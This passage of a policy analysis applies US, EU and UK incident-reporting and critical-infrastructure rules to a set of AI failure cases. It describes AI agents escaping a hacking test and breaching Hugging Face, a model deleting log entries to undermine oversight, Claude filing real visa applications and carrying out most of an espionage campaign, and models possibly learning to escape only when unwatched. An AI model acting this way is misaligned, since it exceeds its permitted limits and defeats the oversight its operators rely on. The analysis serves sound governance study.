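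CISA's guidelines define actor characterization only as the type of actor involved, if known. The category makes sense for human attackers, because a foreign intelligence service is more likely to exploit what it steals than a teenager hacking for fun. OpenAI's agents are neither kind of actor, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.

CISA could treat OpenAI as the actor. The company meant no harm and told Hugging Face once it had connected the two events, so the rating would be low. CISA could instead rate the agents by their capabilities. They spread through Hugging Face's servers fast enough to justify a rating close to that of a skilled criminal or state-backed group. Until July 20, Hugging Face did not know who the actor was, so the accurate answer was "unknown." The White House acknowledged in its fact sheet on PPD-41 that responders may not know the perpetrator at first.

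Rating the agents by ability seems best while an attack is under way, because responders need to know how fast the intruder is moving and what it may reach next. The agents' lack of malice did not slow them down. The rating should fall once the developer has found the agents and shut them down because, unlike a foreign intelligence service, they probably would not come back.

Who is treated as the actor also affects which incidents are grouped together. Rated separately, the small unintended actions would mostly be level 0 or 1, though the RubyGems incident might be level 2 because the site had to close registration for four days. The OSCE notes that the US system considers whether incidents are connected when it assesses a campaign. But a campaign normally has a common purpose, and agents from the same developer may attack different sites for unrelated reasons.

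The Medicare breach would get a low technical score, but harm to US foreign relations also counts under PPD-41. The Australian prime minister publicly complained about OpenAI, not the US government, so level 2 is more likely than level 3.

### The espionage campaign and the weight theft

The espionage campaign fits the scale best. PPD-41 allows officials to assess the intrusions together, and the attacker's state backing suggests harm to national security. The level is uncertain because the victims' names are not public. Level 3 or 4 would be reasonable if the attackers got into a US agency or a major American chemical company, but the campaign might stay at level 2 if they got into only a few foreign companies.

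None of the eight categories records that Claude carried out most of the attack. This makes little difference to the victims, who need the same help whether a person or a model stole their files. It matters more for predicting the next attack, because a group that needs people for only a handful of decisions per target can attack many more targets with the same staff.

The weight theft is also a cyber incident, because someone copied confidential information from a company's computers. But it would probably score low for something so dangerous. The company's services work normally, so there is no functional impact. The stolen weights count as proprietary information, the same category as an ordinary company's trade secrets. The thief is unknown. Recoverability would get the worst rating, since the company cannot retrieve the copy, but the score is an average, which limits how much one category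 can raise it.

Potential impact is the category most likely to mislead. It measures what the country would lose if the victim stopped providing its service, whereas the danger in a weight theft is that someone else gains the model, which in this case is better at attacking computers than anything on the market.

Officials who applied PPD-41's definition directly could easily reach level 3. Someone who steals such a model probably intends to use or sell it, and either would be likely to harm national security. Under the response plan, the three lead federal centres jointly assess the severity of a potentially significant incident, so a low score would not prevent them from assigning a higher level. A low score could still delay that decision if it meant that a senior official read the report later.

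### Incidents with no intruder

The internal deception is a cyber incident on a literal reading of PPD-41, even though nobody broke in and the model presumably had permission to use the logs it altered. The deletions damaged the integrity of information on a computer network. The developer's failed safeguard could also count as a vulnerability in its internal controls.

The event would still score at or near zero because no service stopped, no data left the company, and a backup held the missing entries. No category measures whether the developer can trust its own monitoring. The highest option for functional impact includes the phrase "loss of control", but it refers to a critical system becoming unavailable to its operators, not to an AI system acting against its developer's intentions.

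The bioweapon help is harder to fit into the definition. The user, who had an ordinary account, got answers from the model through a computer network, but the conversation did not threaten the integrity, confidentiality or availability of any computer or data. The best argument for including it is that the model's safeguards are internal controls with a flaw that other dangerous users could exploit. But this stretches a provision about security weaknesses to cover a product that gives out dangerous knowledge.

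Even if officials accepted that argument, they would have little to score, because there is no compromised network in which to locate the activity and no damaged system to recover. The bioweapon help is therefore probably not a cyber incident, and a federal response would have to come through other channels, such as law enforcement. The psychological harm falls outside the definition for the same reason, however many people it affects.

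The AI outage, by contrast, is a cyber incident even though it had no attacker, because the faulty update made a networked service unusable. The hospital disruption and the power cut caused demonstrable harm to public health and safety, so level 3 is appropriate. Matishak reports that after the real outages of November 2026, officials stressed that they had no indication of a coordinated cyberattack. That affects whom to investigate, but under PPD-41 an outage without an attacker can still be a significant cyber incident.

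### The case for a flexible standard

The main defence of PPD-41 is that its central test only requires officials to judge that harm is likely, so they do not have to wait for it to occur. The test also does not depend on a list of technologies or methods, so a directive from 2016 can cover the theft of a frontier model. A more precise rule written that year would probably have omitted such a theft.

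The levels serve a modest purpose within government, which is to show senior officials quickly how serious an incident is, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *No, the White House Did Not Create a Color-Coded Alert System*. The article, by a former official, describes how a news headline could send an agency head into a panic, while specialists who saw attacks every day could become too used to them. A rough common scale helps with both problems, even if two analysts sometimes disagree by a level.

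Raters can disagree even more when the harm is political. In 2016 hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, and The Christian Science Monitor asked the cybersecurity expert Herbert Lin to rate the attack. Lin put it between orange and red, but said people would disagree about whether a particular election result threatened the country's stability. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from the University of Maryland, criticizes PPD-41 for giving no standard way to place an incident on the scale. CISA's scoring system makes ratings more consistent, but its fixed categories lose some of the flexibility that makes the directive useful for AI.

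The word "likely" causes a separate problem. Suppose the failure behind the bioweapon help had a 2% chance of leading to an attack that killed 10,000 people. The expected loss would be 200 lives, but the attack would not be likely, so the failure would stay at level 2 even under a generous definition of a cyber incident. An outage certain to cost businesses a noticeable amount of money could reach level 3. A probability threshold works reasonably well when the possible harms are similar in size, but it works badly for frontier AI because some of the most serious failures are unlikely to cause harm in any one case.

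Even with flexible judgement, officials can rate the theft of a model's weights correctly only if they know what the model can do, and the developer has the test results. Under CISA's guidelines, reporting is voluntary for everyone except federal civilian agencies.

### The "significant incident" and the "major incident"

Two other federal labels use similar language. One is the "significant incident" that the Secretary of Homeland Security may declare under the Cyber Response and Recovery Act of 2021. The Act covers nearly the same interests as PPD-41, but the Secretary may declare an incident only when the usual resources will probably not be enough. The Hugging Face breach would not meet this condition because the company repaired its own systems, and the AI outage would not meet it because the developer fixed it in 11 hours. The espionage campaign might meet it if the attackers were still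 inside several agencies' networks. After a theft of model weights, the Act's recovery fund could pay to secure the developer's network but could not recover the stolen copy.

The other label, "major incident", comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which applies to federal agencies. Unlike PPD-41's definition of an ordinary incident, FISMA's includes a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable use policies, even if no system is at risk. When an agency's security staff identify a possible compromise of a federal system, the agency has one hour to notify CISA, which replies within another hour with a severity rating.

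An agency must report a *major* incident to Congress within seven days. The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the criteria, and the affected agency decides whether an incident meets them. CISA suggests that the agency call an incident major if CISA rates it at level 3. Every major incident counts as a significant cyber incident under PPD-41, meaning one that is likely to cause demonstrable harm to the same national interests.

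Claude's 20 incomplete visa applications would probably be an ordinary incident at most. The State Department's visa system would contain false records that nobody had authorised, and creating them may have broken the website's terms of use. But the applications disrupted no service and exposed no data, and 20 is trivial next to the number the department receives. They would be at level 0, far below a major incident. The department's security staff might never have noticed them, because they look much like applications that people started and abandoned.

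The result would be different if a model submitted 200,000 complete applications and delayed real applicants by months. The harm to foreign relations and public confidence would be easy to show, and the department would have seven days to tell Congress. FISMA would still not require the model's developer to report the incident, even if its logs were the only record of where the applications came from.

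## US federal rules and requests for incident reports

Officials can rate an incident on the federal severity scale only if they hear about it. As of December 2026, no federal rule requires a developer to report a failure specifically because its AI model caused it. The two rules that come closest are general ones: CIRCIA will require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents once CISA's final rule takes effect, and a securities rule requires listed companies to tell investors about serious ones. Since September, the White House and three federal agencies have also asked AI developers for reports or for promises of better control, but these requests are not legally binding.

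### What CIRCIA will require

CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, according to Mascellino, and does not appear to have published it by early December. The draft is not public, and the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) says it is unclear how much CISA changed its 2024 proposal. Many companies had asked for a narrower rule. The rule may not bind anyone as soon as it is published, because under the U.S. Code its duties begin on dates that the rule itself sets.

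The 2024 proposal is therefore the best guide to who will have to report. It covers companies in critical infrastructure sectors that are too large to count as small businesses or that meet one of several sector-specific criteria. A large AI developer would probably be covered because of its size, as an information technology company. It would also be covered if it knowingly sold software to the federal government or sold software that runs with privileged access to a computer, as some AI agents do.

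Covered companies must report a *substantial cyber incident*, which the proposal defines by the statute's thresholds, such as a substantial loss of confidentiality or a disruption of business. Reports are due within 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment. If a company fails to report, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and refer the company for possible exclusion from federal contracts.

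The weight theft would count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. The developer notices the unusual transfer on March 4 and establishes on March 9 that the copy is complete. Its reporting deadline would fall between March 7 and March 12, depending on when suspicion became reasonable belief. Many companies told CISA that the reporting period should start only when a company has confirmed an incident, which would make the deadline March 12.

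Even a report filed on time might not alarm anyone, because the statute does not require it to cover what a stolen model can do. The required contents include the affected systems, the kinds of information taken and the effect on the company's operations. The developer could truthfully report that it had lost proprietary information and that its operations were normal.

### Misusing permitted access

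The U.S. Code (2024) counts an event as an incident only if it jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority". PPD-41's definition has no such phrase. The phrase is usually easy to apply to human intruders, who have no authority to be in the network, but it is harder to apply to AI agents, because companies give them passwords and permissions for their work.

In the internal deception, the model had permission to use the logs from which it deleted 40 entries. If "authority" means permission to use a system, the deletions were authorised and no cyber incident occurred. If it means permission to take a specific action, the deletions were unauthorised, because the developer had asked the model to check the logs and never delete from them.

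The Supreme Court chose the narrower reading for a different law, the federal computer crime statute, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reasons for using it did not matter. CIRCIA has different wording and a different purpose, so a court need not follow that decision. A narrow reading makes more sense in a criminal statute, where a broad one could send people to prison for shopping on a work computer.

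The broader reading is better for reporting. According to Mascellino, the new voluntary reporting form that CISA released in November 2026 includes a question about whether an incident involved an insider threat, and insiders often misuse access that their employer gave them. Under the narrower reading, a company that gave its agents unlimited permissions could also lose its whole customer database to one of them without having a cyber incident, while a more careful company would have to report the same loss.

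The internal deception would probably not have to be reported under CIRCIA on either reading, because the loss was small and a backup held the missing entries. The AI outage is easily large enough. All 40 American hospitals have more than 100 beds, so the proposal would cover them, and the faulty update disrupted their ability to treat patients. But the developer was entitled to update a model on its own servers. Whether the outage counts as "without lawful authority" depends on whether that phrase applies to the update or to the loss of service, which nobody authorised.

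Before CISA drafted the rule, the internet company Cloudflare and several banking associations asked it to count only malicious incidents. The proposal instead covers substantial cyber incidents "regardless of cause". That wording favours including the outage, but the outage would still have to qualify as a cyber incident. If it does, CISA could receive 41 reports about one faulty update, from the 40 hospitals and the grid operator, and perhaps a 42nd from the developer about its own service.

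### When a test escapes

CIRCIA's exception for security tests applies only when an entity acts in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner or operator. OpenAI's test began as an authorised attempt to measure how well its models could hack. But the agents broke into systems owned by Hugging Face, which had not requested a test, so the exception would not apply to that breach.

The July 19 intrusion into OpenAI's research cluster is less straightforward, because OpenAI owned the cluster and was running the agents. The intrusion probably does not meet the "specific request" condition, since nothing suggests that OpenAI asked the agents to attack the cluster, though a generous reader might call it a test that went too far. It is also doubtful whether an agent is an "entity" or can act in good faith.

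The same problem could arise with ordinary security work. Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test a spare server, and the firm's AI agent moves on to the live patient records. The hospital requested a test, but not of those records. If the agent then reached the systems of the hospital's cloud provider, the exception would clearly not apply, because the provider did not request a test.

Even without the exception, CIRCIA would not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The U.S. Code limits the duty to incidents "experienced by a covered entity", and the proposal counts only effects on that entity's own systems and operations.

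If Hugging Face were large enough to be covered, it would have 72 hours to report the breach and would have to identify anyone it reasonably believed responsible. It could not have named anyone before July 20, when OpenAI contacted it, and it would then have had to send CISA an update. OpenAI would have to report only what the agents did to OpenAI. The agents read 956 stored passwords and keys on the research cluster, which is probably a substantial loss of confidentiality. A report on that intrusion would have been due by about July 22.

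In the espionage campaign, too, any American banks or chemical manufacturers that the attackers got into would probably have to report, but Anthropic would not. The Medicare breach falls outside CIRCIA because the victim was a foreign agency, and the small unintended actions probably did too little damage to any covered company to require a report. The psychological harm and the bioweapon help are not cyber incidents, since neither compromised a computer or any data.

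A developer can still voluntarily tell CISA about an attack that its model carried out. Mascellino notes that a federal programme can protect such information from public disclosure.

### What a listed company must tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted a cyber rule in July 2023. The rule requires listed companies to disclose any *material* cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use to announce major events. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. After discovering an incident, a company must decide whether it is material "without unreasonable delay", and if it is, the company must file within four business days of that decision.

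The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence, or a series of related ones, on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information on them. The SEC explained when it adopted the rule that an accident counts as unauthorised. The AI outage could therefore be a cybersecurity incident under the securities rule even if it is not a cyber incident under CIRCIA.

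Suppose the developer in the weight theft is listed on a US exchange. The theft fits the definition, so the question is whether investors would care. They probably would if the company earned nearly all its revenue from its models, because a rival with the stolen copy could sell the same product or learn how to build it. The company could argue that it had lost no customers and that nobody was known to have used the copy. That argument would be stronger for a conglomerate that earned most of its money from advertising, because the theft might barely affect its share price, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

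If the company decided on Monday, March 9, that the theft was material, it would have to file by Friday, March 13. The filing would describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. Harm to other people would matter only as far as it threatened the company with lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale treats the harms of its products this way. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the prospectus warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

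Form 8-K is public, which is a serious drawback here because filing it would reveal to every government and criminal group that a copy of a powerful hacking model was in circulation. The company can delay the filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it. A company that wants a delay has to involve the Justice Department within days, so the government may learn more from the delay request than from the filing.

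Banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05, arguing in part that early disclosure can help attackers. This argument is debatable for most breaches, since investors can fairly expect to know what their company lost. The argument is more persuasive for stolen weights, which remain dangerous long after the developer has repaired its network.

### The White House's requests

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump. Duball describes it as a four-point plan focused on internal controls and independent audits. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, and have an independent board committee review progress. The commitment mainly addresses preventing incidents,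 not reporting them. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The request for reports came on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Claude was supposed to fill out a practice form. When that form failed to load, Claude found the real one on a government website and used it instead. Anthropic itself told the government about the applications, and the department processed none of them.

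The White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) responded that developers must immediately disclose any incident with their models and quickly remedy any harm it caused. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders addressed all AI companies, not only the six that had signed the commitment, and warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification.

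Despite the word "must", the statement does not create a legal duty. A president can sometimes compel companies to hand over information. In 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order requiring developers of the largest models to report safety-test results, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and nothing suggests that the October statement invoked the Act. A developer that ignored the statement would risk harming its relations with the government, an important customer, but would not break the law.

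The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and assigned the reporting system to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (instructions that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force has until February 12, 2027, 120 days after that meeting, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

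Michael does not appear to have published a protocol by early December. Without one, developers do not know what the government considers an incident, whether "immediately" means an hour or a week, or which office to contact. The Philadelphia police tip shows why it matters when the reporting period starts. Hoefer reports that Claude submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The delay is weeks shorter if measured from detection rather than from when Claude submitted the tip.

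### Control incidents

The most precise federal definition comes from a voluntary document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published on October 16, 2026. It lists ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It defines a *control incident* as significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that undermine the limits its operator has set on a task, or the operator's means of human oversight. Such actions count even if they affect nobody outside the company.

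This reverses the approach of CIRCIA and the securities rule. The document identifies a cybersecurity incident by its target, the computer system or information under threat, and a control incident by its source, the AI system that acted. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. A control incident need not involve hacking. The document's examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments.

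The internal deception fits this definition better than any other federal one. The model made the deletions without being told to, they undermined the staff's ability to oversee other agents, and the definition does not require outside harm. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches also qualify, because OpenAI had not told its agents to attack either one. Among the small unintended actions, the RubyGems packages and the wiki edits probably count, and Hoefer argues that the visa applications look like a control incident too. It is less clear whether a single false tip to the police counts, because the agent's actions must be "significant".

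The word "uninstructed" excludes several failures that are at least as dangerous as those the definition covers. An agent's action counts as instructed if its operator or an adversary directed it, which rules out the bioweapon help and the espionage campaign, even though Claude did most of the work in the campaign. The definition also excludes the weight theft, which an outsider committed, and the AI outage, a malfunction in which no agent overstepped its limits. It excludes the psychological harm too, unless a harmful conversation counts as an agent's uninstructed action, which seems a forced reading.

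This gap is reasonable in a document about agents that go beyond their instructions, because a developer needs different defences against a malicious user. Michael's planned system is also supposed to cover hacks and jailbreaks, so it might cover the espionage campaign. It is unclear whether it would cover a user who asked for help with a bioweapon and got it without a jailbreak.

The practices also cover a *control near-miss*, an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer notes that developers can share information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, which was at least a near miss and arguably already a control incident. Reporting this at the time could have given the government about six weeks' warning before the agents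 entered Hugging Face's servers. But staff would have had to recognise the importance of what they saw, and even the security alert in June did not lead them to stop the test.

The document does not rank control incidents by severity. It advises each developer to create its own scoring system and leaves common severity scores to future work. Two developers could therefore give the same event different scores, and each could use its own score to decide how fully to respond. NIST is also still working out how to divide responsibility among the companies that develop, deploy and use a model. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice about a workshop NIST held in May, lists that question among the agency's future tasks.

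### Protection for companies that report

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before volunteering detailed accounts of their mistakes. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps someone trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of violating a California computer crime law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

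In November 2026 the White House task force advised federal agencies to go easier on companies that report incidents. Accounts differ on whether this would protect AI developers or the companies that AI attacks. The most detailed account available, a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), describes limits on regulatory liability for companies "affected by AI-driven cyberattacks", because existing security standards may be out of date. The task force also wanted operators of critical infrastructure to be better protected from punitive regulatory action. On this account, the advice would mainly protect the companies that are attacked.

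A developer could benefit from the advice when it is the victim, as in the weight theft. It might also try to use a broader part of the advice, under which agencies should give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. OpenAI could argue that telling the government about its agents' attack on Hugging Face would be such a report. That would apply the advice beyond the victims it was written for, and agencies are free to reject the argument or the advice itself. Regulatory flexibility also would not stop a private lawsuit like the one OpenAI faces.

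The same newsletter describes a new presidential memorandum that is relevant to the bioweapon help. To sell to federally funded researchers, synthetic DNA companies must screen their orders and report suspicious ones to federal authorities. The DNA supplier would have an order to report only if the user placed one. In the constructed case the user has bought nothing, so the AI developer is the only company with anything to report.

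### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would require AI developers to report safety incidents to the federal government. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. The bill would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue. Developers would have 72 hours to report a *critical safety incident* to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An earlier draft gave them 15 days.

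The bill has four triggers for a report, and three of them require no harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- a model deceives its own developer in order to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception
- the developer loses control of a model

The remaining trigger requires actual harm. The bill ties its strongest powers to *catastrophic risk*, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage to property. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days at first, and then for 90, if the Secretary found such a risk to be imminent.

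The bill would require developers to report both the weight theft and the internal deception, so it covers these incidents much better than CIRCIA does. Whether developers must report the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches depends on what "loss of control" means, which the bill does not define clearly enough. If any escape from a test environment counts, the developer must report both breaches and probably most of the small unintended actions. If the developer must also be unable to stop the model, OpenAI could respond that it shut the test down soon after it noticed the problem.

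The other failures would probably go unreported. In the espionage and bioweapon cases, the models did what their users asked, and neither case led to deaths. The AI outage killed nobody and probably caused far less than $1 billion in property damage. The psychological harm may have affected more people than all the other failures combined, but it is spread over many conversations instead of occurring in a single incident.

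Broad triggers would give the government more warnings, but they could also encourage developers to train their models against the behaviour that leads to reports. The number of reports would fall whether this training produced models that stopped trying to escape, which would be welcome, or models that escaped only when nobody was watching, which would be dangerous. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to subpoena records, so the government would find it hard to tell which had happened.

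The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus "elusive". If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it became law, it would override the incident-reporting requirements that California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

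## Critical infrastructure designations

Many incident rules depend on whether the victim is part of critical infrastructure. CIRCIA will require reports only from companies in critical infrastructure sectors, and under PPD-41 federal agencies must form a joint response group when a significant incident affects certain infrastructure companies. Governments decide in advance what is critical, mainly by asking how its failure would affect the country.

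### The 16 US sectors

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Congress adopted this definition in 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

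Presidents decide which parts of the economy meet the definition. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, usually called NSM-22, kept 16 sectors and gave each one or two lead agencies:

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear |
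| Homeland Security, with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security, with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Agriculture, with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

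The lead agency is the sector's day-to-day contact in the federal government. It assesses risks, passes on intelligence and arranges technical help, but it does not necessarily regulate the sector.

A company usually belongs to a sector because of its business, and no official has to name it. But CISA does compile an unpublished list of *systemically important entities*, organisations whose disruption could cause cascading harm across the country. Under NSM-22, this list replaces one required by a 2013 executive order, which covered infrastructure where a cyber incident could be catastrophic for a region or the country. PPD-41 uses the same description in its rule on mandatory coordination groups, so being listed probably affects the federal response more than belonging to a sector does. The 2013 order barred officials from listing commercial IT products or consumer IT services, which might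 have kept a chatbot off the list. NSM-22 does not repeat that exclusion in its description of the new list.

Officials have found it hard to decide what belongs on lists of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service reports that a federal database of vital assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations separately. After reforms, a shorter priority list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top category. Officials would also have to decide how to count AI systems, because they could list a model that 40 hospitals use as one asset or as 40.

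### What still stands in December 2026

The 16 sectors remain in place after the change of administration, but in March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework that let companies discuss their weaknesses with officials in private. The same month, President Trump ordered a shift of responsibility to the states and asked for new policy documents. According to the Congressional Research Service, those documents were still unavailable a year later.

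NSM-22 appears to remain in force. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) still described it in June as the governing framework, and the White House does not appear to have published a replacement.

Some sectors shared less information with the government because they had lost legal protection. The oil and gas industry stopped sharing the findings of its cyber working group, according to the think tank FDD (2026). In July 2026 Homeland Security introduced a framework called ANCHOR-CI, with councils for sectors, industries, regions and cross-sector threats. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that CISA appoints the members and that key meetings are exempt from public transparency laws.

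CISA is also shifting its focus from whole sectors to individual organisations. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, called the new priority the "crown jewels" of infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. By November CISA had picked about 100 vital companies for security talks (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). It is unclear whether any of them is an AI developer. The agency's new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

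### What a US designation changes

Apart from CIRCIA, designation alone creates few duties. NSM-22 directed agencies to develop minimum security requirements, but they can enforce these only with powers Congress has given them.

The benefits are more immediate. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often free. The secret list guides which organisations get federal help first. If an intelligence agency learns of a specific and credible threat, NSM-22 requires it to tell bodies such as the FBI and CISA, which should promptly warn the target. Operators with security clearances can also see a classified annual assessment of threats. If a foreign government wants to steal a frontier developer's weights, these warnings may be more useful to the developer than the security software.

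Because of cuts at CISA, a newly designated company might get less help than the policy promises. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), CISA never replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025 and did not get initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, though other agencies did. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reports that the agency is rolling back services for critical infrastructure.

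### The EU's critical, essential and important entities

The EU has two main directives on critical infrastructure. Both date from December 2022 and bind organisations through national laws. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals mainly with threats other than cyberattacks, such as floods, sabotage and terrorism. It covers 11 sectors, including energy, health, digital infrastructure and public administration.

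Member states had until July 17, 2026, to identify their *critical entities*. An organisation qualifies if it provides an essential service and has infrastructure in the country, and if an incident would significantly disrupt that service or others that depend on it. States have to consider how many people use the service, the organisation's market share and whether there are alternatives.

A critical entity must assess its risks, protect itself against them, and report incidents that significantly disrupt its essential service or could do so. The first report is due within 24 hours and a detailed one within a month. These duties generally start ten months after the state notifies the organisation, which means mid-2027 for an entity identified at the July deadline. Digital infrastructure companies are exempt from most of these duties because the other directive, NIS2, covers their security.

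NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, automatically covers organisations in 18 sectors that have at least 50 staff, or whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It also covers some smaller ones. Large organisations in the most critical sectors are usually *essential entities*, and most of the rest are *important entities*. Both have the same duty to report. Authorities can inspect essential entities at any time, but they generally investigate important ones only after evidence of a violation. Countries must set maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher.

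Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that depend on computer networks. The definition does not require an attacker and has no equivalent of CIRCIA's phrase "without lawful authority". An incident is *significant* if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people.

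An organisation reports a significant incident to its national authority or cyber response team in three steps:

- within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, an early warning that indicates whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected
- within 72 hours of becoming aware, a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact
- within one month of that notification, a final report with the likely root cause, or a progress report if the incident is still going on

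A European Commission regulation from 2024 adds precise thresholds for cloud providers, data centres and some other digital companies. An incident at these companies is significant if it causes or could cause the theft of trade secrets, a death, or a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a cloud provider, a complete loss of service for more than 30 minutes also counts as significant.

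### The UK's designation of data centres

In September 2024 the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, its first new designation since 2015. The government promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and coordination with the emergency services during an incident. The designation did not require data centres to do anything.

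In November 2025, the UK government introduced a separate bill to impose legal duties. The bill would regulate most data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt and require reports of serious incidents within 24 and 72 hours. The UK therefore separated government support from legal duties, which NIS2 combines. Its designation covers the data centres where models run but not the companies that develop them.

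### Which AI organisations are covered

| | US sectors | EU critical entities | NIS2 | UK designation of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Probably, as an IT company | Unlikely | Probably, if it counts as a cloud provider | Only its UK data centres |
| Model repository, such as Hugging Face | Probably, as an IT company | Unlikely | Probably, if it counts as a cloud provider | No |
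| Cloud data centre | Yes, within IT | If a state identifies it | Yes, if large enough | Yes |
| Hospital that relies on a model | Yes | If a state identifies it | Yes, if large enough | No, but health was already a critical sector |

Whether the EU's NIS2 directive covers AI developers depends on its definition of cloud computing. NIS2 defines this as on-demand access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble includes software that companies sell as an online service. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet fits this description fairly well, and so does Hugging Face, which runs models for customers as well as storing them. A developer that only publishes weights for download probably does not.

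A company that NIS2 covers is not necessarily critical infrastructure under EU law. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive defines critical infrastructure as what is necessary for an essential service. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that Hugging Face does not yet qualify as critical infrastructure. The definition also matters for the AI Act, which lists the disruption of critical infrastructure as a category of serious incident.

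Sources disagree about whether US data centres count as critical infrastructure. The American Security Project argues that because the industry has no designation under NSM-22, no agency is responsible for analysing new risks to it or leading a national response. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI data centres as part of existing critical infrastructure but without security requirements of their own. New America's description is more accurate for cloud companies, which belong to the IT sector and have Homeland Security as their lead agency. The American Security Project is right, however, that no agency has the specific job of protecting data centres. In the EU, NIS2 explicitly covers data centres but excludes those that a company runs purely for its own use, such as a developer's private training cluster.

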